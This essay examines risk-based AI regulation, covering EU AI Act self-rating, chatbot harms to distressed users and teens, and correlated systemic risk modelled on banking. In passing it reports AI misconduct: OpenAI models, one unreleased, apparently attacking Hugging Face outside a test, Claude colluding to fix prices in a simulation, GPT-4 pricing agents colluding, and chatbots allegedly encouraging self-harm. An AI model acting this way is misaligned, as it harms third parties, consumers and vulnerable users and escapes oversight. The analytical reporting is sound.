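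*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department in charge. The potential violations were unproven, and 32 companies are too few to represent the city. Even so, the gap suggests that a low count of violations may depend more on how inspectors look for them than on how well employers comply.

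The EU's registration duty would prevent some of this, because a provider that exempts a listed system has to leave a record, but it would miss providers that wrongly conclude their product isn't on the list and so record nothing.

### Models that are still in testing

An AI system's legal status also depends on when something goes wrong. The Act exempts research, development, and pre-release testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawmakers presumably had in mind experiments confined to a laboratory.

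The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not fit that pattern. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model that OpenAI said was chiefly responsible. The second model's unreleased status matters legally because the duties for the most capable models, including the duty to report serious incidents, start when a provider places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

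On a strict reading, the Act's heaviest duties may not have applied to the model that did most of the damage, but there are good arguments against that reading. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption works when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. That situation looks much like testing in real-world conditions. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may come under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The Act's preamble gives that view some support because it exempts models used purely for internal processes only if they do not affect people's rights.

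OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident, so the regulator learned of it despite the gap. But officials should not have to depend on a company's goodwill to learn that one of its models has attacked another firm. The first ruling may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Office could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If it does, the companies will probably cite the testing exemption in their defence.

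The episode shows that the most capable systems can go unexamined, as well as the least capable. But it is a single case, and it came to light because the victim noticed.

### The case for fixed categories

None of this shows that the EU should have sorted AI systems some other way. With a list, a firm can check how a product would be classified before spending money on it. Bello y Villarino and colleagues criticise the EU's boundary but accept that a law binding companies in many countries needs clearer lines than a government's internal guidance. In their own data, two informed raters who applied the state's open-ended warning signs to the same short descriptions agreed only about half the time, and a company should not face a fine that depends on which official reads its file.

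Self-rating also has practical advantages. If officials had to approve every rating, the imaginary country with 20 inspectors would need to look at 20,000 systems before it inspected any of them. Most of those ratings would be easy to check without an expert, since a spam filter, for example, clearly doesn't decide asylum claims. Providers also know their products better than any official does.

So it is quite possible that the great majority of self-ratings are right, but the low-risk tier is so large that even a small error rate produces many errors. In that imaginary country, 17,000 systems had no duties and 3,000 did. Suppose that providers rated 95% of the 17,000 correctly. The other 5%, or 850 systems, should have duties but don't, and they make up 22% of all the systems that should. At an error rate of 1%, there would be 170 such systems. At 20%, there would be 3,400, more than the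 3,000 that do have duties.

The EU database will help officials find out which of these figures is most accurate, but only for systems whose providers acknowledge that they are on the list. To find the others, officials would have to check a random sample of the low-risk tier.

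## Can many small risks outweigh a few large ones?

Even if providers rated every system correctly, the low-risk tier might still do more harm in total than the systems regulators examine, because it is so much larger. To test that idea by itself, assume for now that no system affects any other and that each harm happens independently. The expected harm from a group of AI systems over a year is then:

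expected harm = number of systems × users per system × chance of harm per user × severity of the harm

The first two terms give the group's reach, which counts a person once for each system she uses. The last two give the expected harm per user. The EU's list of high-risk uses mainly reflects harm per user, because reach does not affect a system's rating.

The formula uses averages, so it underestimates total harm when the most popular systems are also the most dangerous. Suppose one app has a million users and harms one in a thousand of them, while another has a thousand users and harms nobody. Together they harm 1,000 people, but multiplying the averages gives only about 500. An official with good data should calculate the harm from each system separately and add the results.

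### The prevention paradox

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI regulators did. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated it with figures on Down's syndrome, which is more common in the babies of older mothers.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–39 | 21% | 36% | about 1.9 |
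| 40 and over | 1% | 13% | about 14 |

Babies born to women of 40 and over were about 20 times as likely to have Down's syndrome as babies born to women under 30. But the younger women had 78 times as many babies, so they had about four times as many babies with Down's syndrome.

Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can do a population a great deal of good while offering very little to each person who takes part. Seat belts are an example, since most wearers never need them. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, gives the more controversial examples of minimum alcohol prices and routine statin prescriptions.

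Rose contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds and treats the people in most danger, with a population strategy, which lowers everyone's risk a little. He calculated that lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg across a whole population would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. Screening did less well than doctors hoped. In one British study, the 2% of men with the worst screening results had only 12% of the heart attacks over the next five years.

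Risk-based regulation is a high-risk strategy in this sense. Rose counted the cost-effective use of limited resources among the advantages of such strategies, and thought the two approaches seldom had to compete.

### A worked example

The imaginary country from earlier has 20,000 AI systems and enough inspectors to examine 100 a year. Suppose the inspectors pick the 100 most dangerous. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, measure harm in money.

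| | Examined | Unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100 | 19,900 |
| Users per system | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of harm per user per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severity of each harm | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Harms per year | 5,000 | 19,900 |
| Expected harm per year | €50 million | €99.5 million |

The unexamined group does about twice as much harm, because it has about 40 times as many users (199 million against 5 million), while the examined group has 20 times the expected harm per user (€10 against 50 cents). In general, the unexamined group does more harm whenever the ratio between the groups' user numbers is larger than the ratio between their expected harms per user.

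That result is sensitive to the assumed rate of harm. If the unexamined systems harmed one user in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the two totals would be about equal. Telling these rates apart would take a large study, because 10,000 users would include an average of one case at the higher rate and half a case at the lower.

Even when the unexamined systems do more harm in total, regulators may still be right to inspect the systems they do. In the example, each examined system does €500,000 of harm a year and each unexamined one €5,000. If an inspection prevents the same share of harm in either group, inspecting an examined system prevents a hundred times as much. The larger total is a reason to adopt measures that reach thousands of systems at once, such as a simple design rule, rather than to reassign inspectors.

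### When the worst cases dominate

The average severity of €10,000 could come from 5,000 similar harms or from many small ones and one disaster. When rare extreme cases account for much of the total, statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a harm exceeds x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest possible harm, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average harm is αm/(α − 1).

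If the smallest harm from an examined system is €5,000, the average harm is €10,000 when α is 2, as in the table, and €55,000 when α is 1.1. At 1.1, the examined group's total rises to €275 million, nearly three times that of the unexamined group. The examined group has the larger total whenever α is below about 1.34. If α is 1 or lower, the average is infinite and no number of small harms could outweigh it, though real losses have a ceiling.

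A regulator might not notice the difference between α = 2 and α = 1.1 in its records. The median harm rises only from about €7,100 to €9,400, because most of the change is in events that have probably not happened yet. The most capable models are the obvious place to look for a heavy tail, but unexamined systems could have one too if many of them failed together.

### What OpenAI's figures can and cannot show

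Consumer chatbots are a useful real case because one product can reach so many people. The AI Act requires most of them only to disclose that they are machines, although separate duties apply to the most capable models behind them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026. That is over four times the reach of the whole unexamined group in the example.

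OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress. The table multiplies these rates by the 800 million weekly users that ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported at the time, and by the later figure of 900 million. The last column assumes that the rates have not changed since October 2025.

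| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users at 800 million | Users at 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added to get a total. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare events produces false positives. Suppose the true rate of suicidal planning were 0.1%, and a detector caught 80% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them would not be at risk. A detector that missed enough cases would undercount instead, so the true number could be higher or lower than 1.35 million.

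A more basic objection is that ChatGPT may have played no part in these people's distress. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so any product with 900 million users will have many suicidal people among them. To use the formula, a regulator would need to know how much more harm these people suffer than they would without the chatbot, and a count of conversations cannot show that.

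ChatGPT could raise or lower the number of suicide attempts. If its replies led one in 10,000 of those 1.35 million people to an attempt they would not otherwise have made, that would be 135 attempts a week. If its replies also prevented attempts by two in 10,000, ChatGPT would prevent twice as many attempts as it caused. Somebody reading a few hundred conversations would not detect either effect.

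ABC7 News reported that, by OpenAI's account, the company's tools fail to direct people to help 9% of the time. The figure seems to come from a test in which GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Applying 9% to 1.2 million people would therefore probably overstate the number of failures.

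OpenAI also estimates that one model update cut substandard replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But if the estimate is even roughly right, that single update reached more people in distress than any programme of inspections could, much as Rose's population strategy would predict.

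Averages can also hide the users in most danger. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for over three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The same week, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Testers had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, no parent received an alert.

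OpenAI replied that account linking can take hours to work, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A dozen accounts are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are enough to show that parents should not rely on getting an alert promptly.

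### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own characters. Two former Google researchers launched the company in 2021, and it reached a valuation of $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbots had given children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026 (*Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, CNN via Egypt Independent, 2026).

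By then Character.ai had added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since the company had only about 70 staff in 2025 and competed with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

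*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. A court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves, the platform will keep running, but the buyer won't receive the accounts of under-18s. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million accounts.

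Dividing the known cases by 21 million would not give the risk per user. The accounts on sale presumably leave out the children whose cases went to court, many families never sue, and a settlement does not prove that a chatbot caused a death. The case does show that a small firm with light legal duties can reach millions of people, and that parents found the alleged harm before any inspector did.

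It also offers some support for leaving such products to the courts, because lawsuits made the company change. But the change took a long time, and a family that sues a bankrupt company must normally compete with its other creditors for compensation.

### The laws on companion chatbots

American states were already regulating chatbots before the bankruptcy. Their earlier rules covered matters such as disclosure and how chatbots should respond to users in crisis, and California and New York went further in 2026. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family is suing OpenAI. The law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail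 to act could face liability, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Developers must also assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026).

New York followed on 28 October with a law that, from 1 January 2027, prohibits 12 categories of "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s. These include posing as a real person, flattering a child and encouraging secrecy. The state's attorney general can sue, and the penalties include damages and shutting the chatbot down. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell where ordinary friendliness ends. Earlier that month, eight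 states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws.

In effect, these legislators imposed much heavier duties on a whole type of product after a few widely known deaths. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(4)* argues that rare, severe events attract media and political attention, while frequent small harms can accumulate until they too cause serious damage and political conflict. A chatbot that gave millions of teenagers slightly worse advice about food or sleep would probably not have led to either law.

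### The cost of acting on small risks

Intervening everywhere can cost more than it saves. In the worked example, the average user of an unexamined system faces 50 cents of expected harm a year. A measure that halves this is worth 25 cents per user. An age check that takes two minutes costs each user about 33 cents of time if an hour is worth €10, so it would do more harm than good on the average system. The check might still be well worth requiring for a companion chatbot, where the risk to a child could be far higher.

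In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, though its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Rose concluded that removing an artificial hazard is usually safer than giving everyone a new protection, and that people who propose a new protection should have to show that it is safe.

Much of New York's law removes hazards by banning particular features. California's parental alerts instead add a protection, and their side effects depend on how accurately the detector identifies children at risk. At the error rates assumed earlier, nearly half of the alerts would be about children who were not at risk, and some of those children might stop confiding in anyone.

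### Whether small harms add up to a disaster

Adding up risks is fairly uncontroversial when the harm is the same in each case. Rose was counting births with the same condition, and a suicide is no less serious because the chance of it was one in a million. Adding is harder to defend when the harms themselves are small. If ten million people each lose ten minutes to a bad chatbot answer, the total is about 190 years of human time, but hardly anyone would call that as bad as several deaths. A regulator that measures all harms in euros is assuming that enough small harms can outweigh a death.

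The yearly total of many independent harms is also predictable. If 19,900 are expected each year, the actual number will usually be within about 140 of that, a difference of less than 1%. Hospitals, insurers and courts can plan for a steady number, even one that is far too high. They could not plan the same way for a single fault that caused a year's harm in one morning.

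## How can separately low-risk systems be dangerous together?

Hospitals and insurers can plan for a steady yearly total of harm only if the failures that cause it are independent. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, about 10 fail in a typical year, and the chance of 20 or more failing is about one in 300. If instead they all run on one model and fail only when it fails, the average is still 10 a year, but none fail in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year.

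An inspector who tested any one of these systems would find a 1% risk in both cases. What differs is the correlation between failures, which here runs from 0 (the systems fail independently) to 1 (they always fail together). If N systems each fail with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the yearly number of failures is:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

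The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how much a typical year differs from the average. Because the formula multiplies ρ by N − 1, a tiny correlation has a large effect when there are many systems.

| Correlation between any two systems | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | How often a given pair fails in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | Once in 10,000 years |
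| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | Once in about 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | Once in about 900 years |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | Once in 100 years |

A regulator watching a single pair of systems could not tell the first two rows apart, yet the standard deviation in the second row is more than three times that in the first.

Correlation also raises the average cost if many failures at once are harder to handle. Suppose each of the first 50 failures in a year costs €1 million, because technicians and rival products can cover for that many, and each further failure costs €5 million. Independent failures then cost about €10 million a year. The shared model costs €4.8 billion in a year when it fails and nothing otherwise, which averages €48 million a year. Sharing could still be the better choice if the shared model were reliable enough. If its chance of failure were 0.2% instead of 1%, it would cost an average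 of €9.6 million a year, slightly less than the independent systems.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They made up less than 1% of Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on them, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

### Why safe banks can make an unsafe system

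Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, supervisors mostly tried to make the banking system safe by making each bank safe. Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, call this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. In their example, selling an asset when its risk rises is prudent for one bank, but if many banks do it, the price collapses.

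Suppose a bank has €100 million of assets and €5 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. To keep banks safe, its supervisor requires capital of at least 5% of assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has €4 million of capital left, which is enough for only €80 million of assets, so it has to sell €19 million of its remaining €99 million. One bank can probably do that without moving the price. But if every bank holds the same assets and follows the rule by selling them in the same week, the price falls, each bank loses more capital, and each has to sell again.

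Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore reject the view that the crisis happened because regulation did not reach far enough. Highly regulated banks in well-regulated countries were central to it, and more inspections of the same kind would have found those banks following the rules.

### How safe-looking securities failed together

The assets that caused the trouble were products of securitisation, in which a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors claims on the repayments. These claims, called tranches, are ranked so that the junior ones absorb the first losses and the senior ones lose money only if a large part of the pool fails. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) describe in *The Economics of Structured Finance* how this ranking made many tranches far safer than the average loan in the pool, at least on paper.

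Suppose a pool contains two mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if both default. If defaults are independent, that happens 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If both borrowers default whenever house prices fall across the country, and only then, it happens 10% of the time. Each mortgage is equally risky in both cases, so an analyst could judge each loan perfectly and still be wrong about the tranche's risk by a factor of ten. This is one reason Coval and colleagues conclude that securitisation amplifies errors in judging the underlying loans.

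Rating agencies gave many senior tranches their highest grade, AAA, and capital rules let banks hold AAA securities with little capital. Their place in bank supervision was much like that of the low-risk tier in AI regulation. Banks kept many of them, which NYU Stern's *Executive Summary* treats as a way to get around the capital rules.

Many experts thought that securitisation had made the financial system safer by spreading risk among more investors. The International Monetary Fund's directors agreed in March 2006, according to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006). They added that no severe credit downturn had yet fully tested the new markets, and some of them worried that complexity could magnify risks. The IMF's 2007 financial stability report, quoted in *The Sub-prime Crisis*, called trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) "not likely to pose a serious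 systemic threat". It cited tests by investment banks in which most holders of the securities lost nothing, even if house prices fell further than they ever had nationwide.

House prices then fell in most of the United States at once, and borrowers in many different pools defaulted together. Hellwig (2008) points out that subprime securities were a small part of the world's financial system, so their losses alone cannot explain a worldwide crisis. He blames, among other things, investment vehicles that had bought long-term securities with short-term loans. When this funding broke down in August 2007, the securities the vehicles had held pushed market prices down further.

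Each institution had sought the best return at what seemed minimal risk to itself. Haldane and May write in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that "essentially no attention" went to how the new instruments might affect the stability of the whole financial system. Rating agencies graded securities one at a time and made a major mistake about what those securities had in common. The AI Act also rates systems one at a time, so regulators could make a similar mistake.

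### The regulator's dilemma

Investors usually reduce their risk by diversifying. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) show why a regulator may not want every bank to diversify in the same way. In their model, several banks divide their money among several assets. The assets' losses are independent of one another and occasionally very large, and a bank fails if its total loss exceeds its capital. If k banks fail at once, the cost to society is k^s. Two simultaneous failures therefore cost twice as much as one when s is 1, and more than twice as much when s is larger.

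A simplified version has two banks and two assets. In any year, each asset has a 5% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 50%, independently of the other asset. A bank fails if it loses more than 15% of its money.

| | Each bank buys a different asset | Both banks split their money between the two assets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 6% | 2.24% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 11.28% | 0% |
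| Chance that both banks fail | 0.36% | 2.24% |

A bank that splits its money equally between two assets can survive a 20% fall in one, because it loses only 10% overall. It fails if either asset loses half its value or if both lose 20%. Splitting cuts each bank's risk of failure by nearly two-thirds. But when both banks split their money this way, they hold identical portfolios and fail together, so a double failure is about six times as likely as before.

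With these figures, society is better off if both banks split, unless two simultaneous failures cost more than six times as much as one. In that case, a regulator would prefer that the banks stay different, but neither bank would choose to, because each is safer when it splits.

In the full model, the expected cost depends largely on the banks' average risk and how different their portfolios are. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. Their model is deliberately simple, and nobody knows the true value of s for banks, let alone for AI.

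A clinic that needs AI transcription software does best to pick the product with the lowest error rate. If a thousand clinics pick the same product, they all share its remaining errors. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that shared tools can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model of hiring, an algorithm can be more accurate than human judgement for any single firm, yet the firms can make worse hires overall if they all use it.

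### Why size thresholds miss herds

A regulator that looks for danger mainly in the largest firms can overlook the danger from many small firms that behave alike. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) argue in *CoVaR* that 100 institutions that act identically can be as dangerous as one large merged firm. Their example is the American savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s. Savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, threatened the financial system as a group, although none was important enough to do so alone.

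The usual measure of a bank's risk is its value at risk (VaR), the loss that it should exceed only, say, 1% of the time. VaR describes the bank in isolation. Adrian and Brunnermeier's alternative, CoVaR, is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress. They then compare it with the system's value at risk when that bank is having a normal year:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the bank is in distress − CoVaR when the bank is in its median state

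Suppose a bank with €1 trillion of assets and a ΔCoVaR of 4% splits into 1,000 identical clones of €1 billion each. The clones have the same percentage gains and losses, so distress at any one of them indicates as much trouble for the system as distress at the original bank did, and each has a ΔCoVaR of 4%. Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* calls this the "clone property".

The paper also expresses the measure in money, by multiplying the percentage by the firm's size. The original bank then contributes €40 billion and each clone €40 million. A supervisor who examined only firms that contribute more than €1 billion would have examined the original bank but would ignore every clone, though together the clones contribute as much as the bank did.

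Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR for 1,823 American financial firms, using data from 1971 to 2013. Just before the crisis, a firm's own VaR poorly predicted its ΔCoVaR, so a ranking by individual risk would have identified the wrong firms. They warn that ΔCoVaR shows which firms fall together but not which one caused the fall, and that regulators should not use it as an explicit target. It also requires weekly share prices for every firm. AI regulators have no comparable record of when ordinary AI systems fail.

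Brunnermeier and colleagues propose sorting financial firms into four groups and treating each group differently. The AI examples in the last column are rough equivalents and not part of their proposal.

| Group | Financial example | Supervision of each firm | Extra rules to protect the system | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually systemic | A very large, highly connected bank | Full | Yes | A leading general-purpose model |
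| Systemic as part of a herd | Heavily indebted hedge funds | Very limited | Some | A thousand products that run on one small model |
| Large but not systemic | Insurers and pension funds | Full | None | A popular hiring tool that no other system depends on |
| Very small | Small firms with no debt | Minimal rules of conduct | None | A sleep-tracking app |

They could not agree on how to regulate the herd. Some wanted supervisors to keep checking each small firm. Others saw no theoretical case for interfering with the risks such a firm chooses to take, and wanted only simple limits on matters such as borrowing and growth. The disagreement matters for AI because the low-risk tier mixes the second and fourth groups. Inspecting every member of a herd would take far more staff than any regulator has, and each inspection would probably find little wrong.

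### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A group of low-risk AI systems is dangerous only if its members fail together. Products that call the same model will share its outages and many of its errors, but products built on different models might not. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues tested whether more than 350 models make the same errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

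Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it, which weakens any check that uses one model to review another.

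These results probably overstate the danger in some respects. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. Some test questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, so a few of the shared errors may be correct answers. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence of how often two customer service bots would mislead the same customer on the same day. Both papers date from 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger. If the trend has held, the best current models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are shared.

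The effect on individuals can be large. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in five, and a suitable applicant applies to ten employers. If the employers use ten different tools that make independent errors, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million. If they all use the same tool, and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so a bias audit of a single employer would not distinguish between them.

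### Pricing programs that raise prices together

Different kinds of systems can cause harm together. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a risk can arise from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, even if no supplier made a bad decision. The risk may appear only when a customer uses the finished product. No company in the chain has all the information, partly because suppliers keep what they know about their own technology confidential.

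Pricing software offers the best evidence that combinations of systems do harm in real markets. Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change to a public authority, and automatic pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2024). Stations don't announce when they adopt the software, so the economists identified likely adopters by looking for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals.

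They then compared profit margins before and after stations adopted the software. A station with no local competitor did not increase its margin. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The published version found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted.

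If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds a little over 2 cents, or about 90 cents for a 40-litre tank. Few drivers would notice or complain. An inspector who examined either station's software alone would see a program that responds sensibly to its competitor.

The study has two weaknesses. The economists inferred which stations had adopted the software, so they probably misclassified some. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, for instance by having more ambitious managers. To reduce the second problem, the economists predicted adoption from the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which seldom depend on one local market.

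Laboratory work supports the idea that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They punished a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then returned to the higher price. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of pricing to learn this behavior, far more than most shops would ever go through.

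*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which pricing agents built on GPT-4 competed with each other and quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could in a simulated vending business, had persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

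Some economists doubt that such programs collude. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, trace the high prices in simulations like Calvano's to programs that explore too few alternatives and get stuck at a high price before discovering that a lower one would be more profitable. If so, the problem is a flaw in the learning method, and a better program might compete harder. Customers pay the same either way, but the explanation matters for predicting whether the effect will last as the software improves.

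A shared supplier can connect competitors more directly. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them align their rents. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. No court ruled on whether the software raised rents, but the case shows that competition law can sometimes address herd behavior by targeting the shared supplier.

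### What the law counts as systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out to give AI law a definition that reflects what other fields have learned. In finance, one of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, is the risk of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. Another, by Schwarcz, stresses a chain of successive losses that a single event sets off. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues draw four features of a systemic risk:

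- The harm affects a large part of a system.
- It can be collective, which means that it damages an institution or a social function and amounts to more than the sum of individual harms.
- It may be irreversible.
- It spreads through connections that make it hard to predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which AI could produce such a risk. At the first, many organisations depend on one model, so its errors spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the second, several models fail together because they have similar training data or designs. At the third, AI operates inside a large platform, where feedback loops can spread harm. Their example is Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. At the fourth, AI becomes part of an institution such as a police force, and can entrench old biases in its decisions.

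The AI Act covers little of this because it ties systemic risk to a property of one model, whereas decades of research on finance have treated it as a matter of interaction. Hacker and colleagues see no reason why manipulation, discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when a frontier model produces it, since many weaker models can cause the same harm at scale. They add that the Act's computing threshold could miss a small system inside critical infrastructure while catching a large model that hardly anyone uses.

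They think the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, does better. It applies its heaviest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce four groups of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being. The law therefore focuses on a service's reach and its effects on society, regardless of how advanced its technology is.

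Other scholars are more critical of the Digital Services Act. It lists risks without giving a definition, so platforms can negotiate over what the list means, and regulators may have to settle political questions that elected lawmakers left open. Hacker and colleagues' four features are clearer, but they have no numerical thresholds, so applying them requires judgement. An official could probably argue that almost any popular product meets the first one.

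Both laws also have the clone problem. Suppose a service with 90 million EU users becomes 1,000 separate apps with 90,000 users each, all running on the same model. None has close to 45 million users, so the platform duties no longer apply, though a fault in the model would still reach 90 million people. The AI Act would partly fill the gap if the shared model were advanced enough, because the AI Office could then examine the model itself. But the provider of a model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation would normally have only the basic duties for general-purpose models, and neither law would treat the 1,000 apps together as a systemic risk.

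### How far diversity and human checks help

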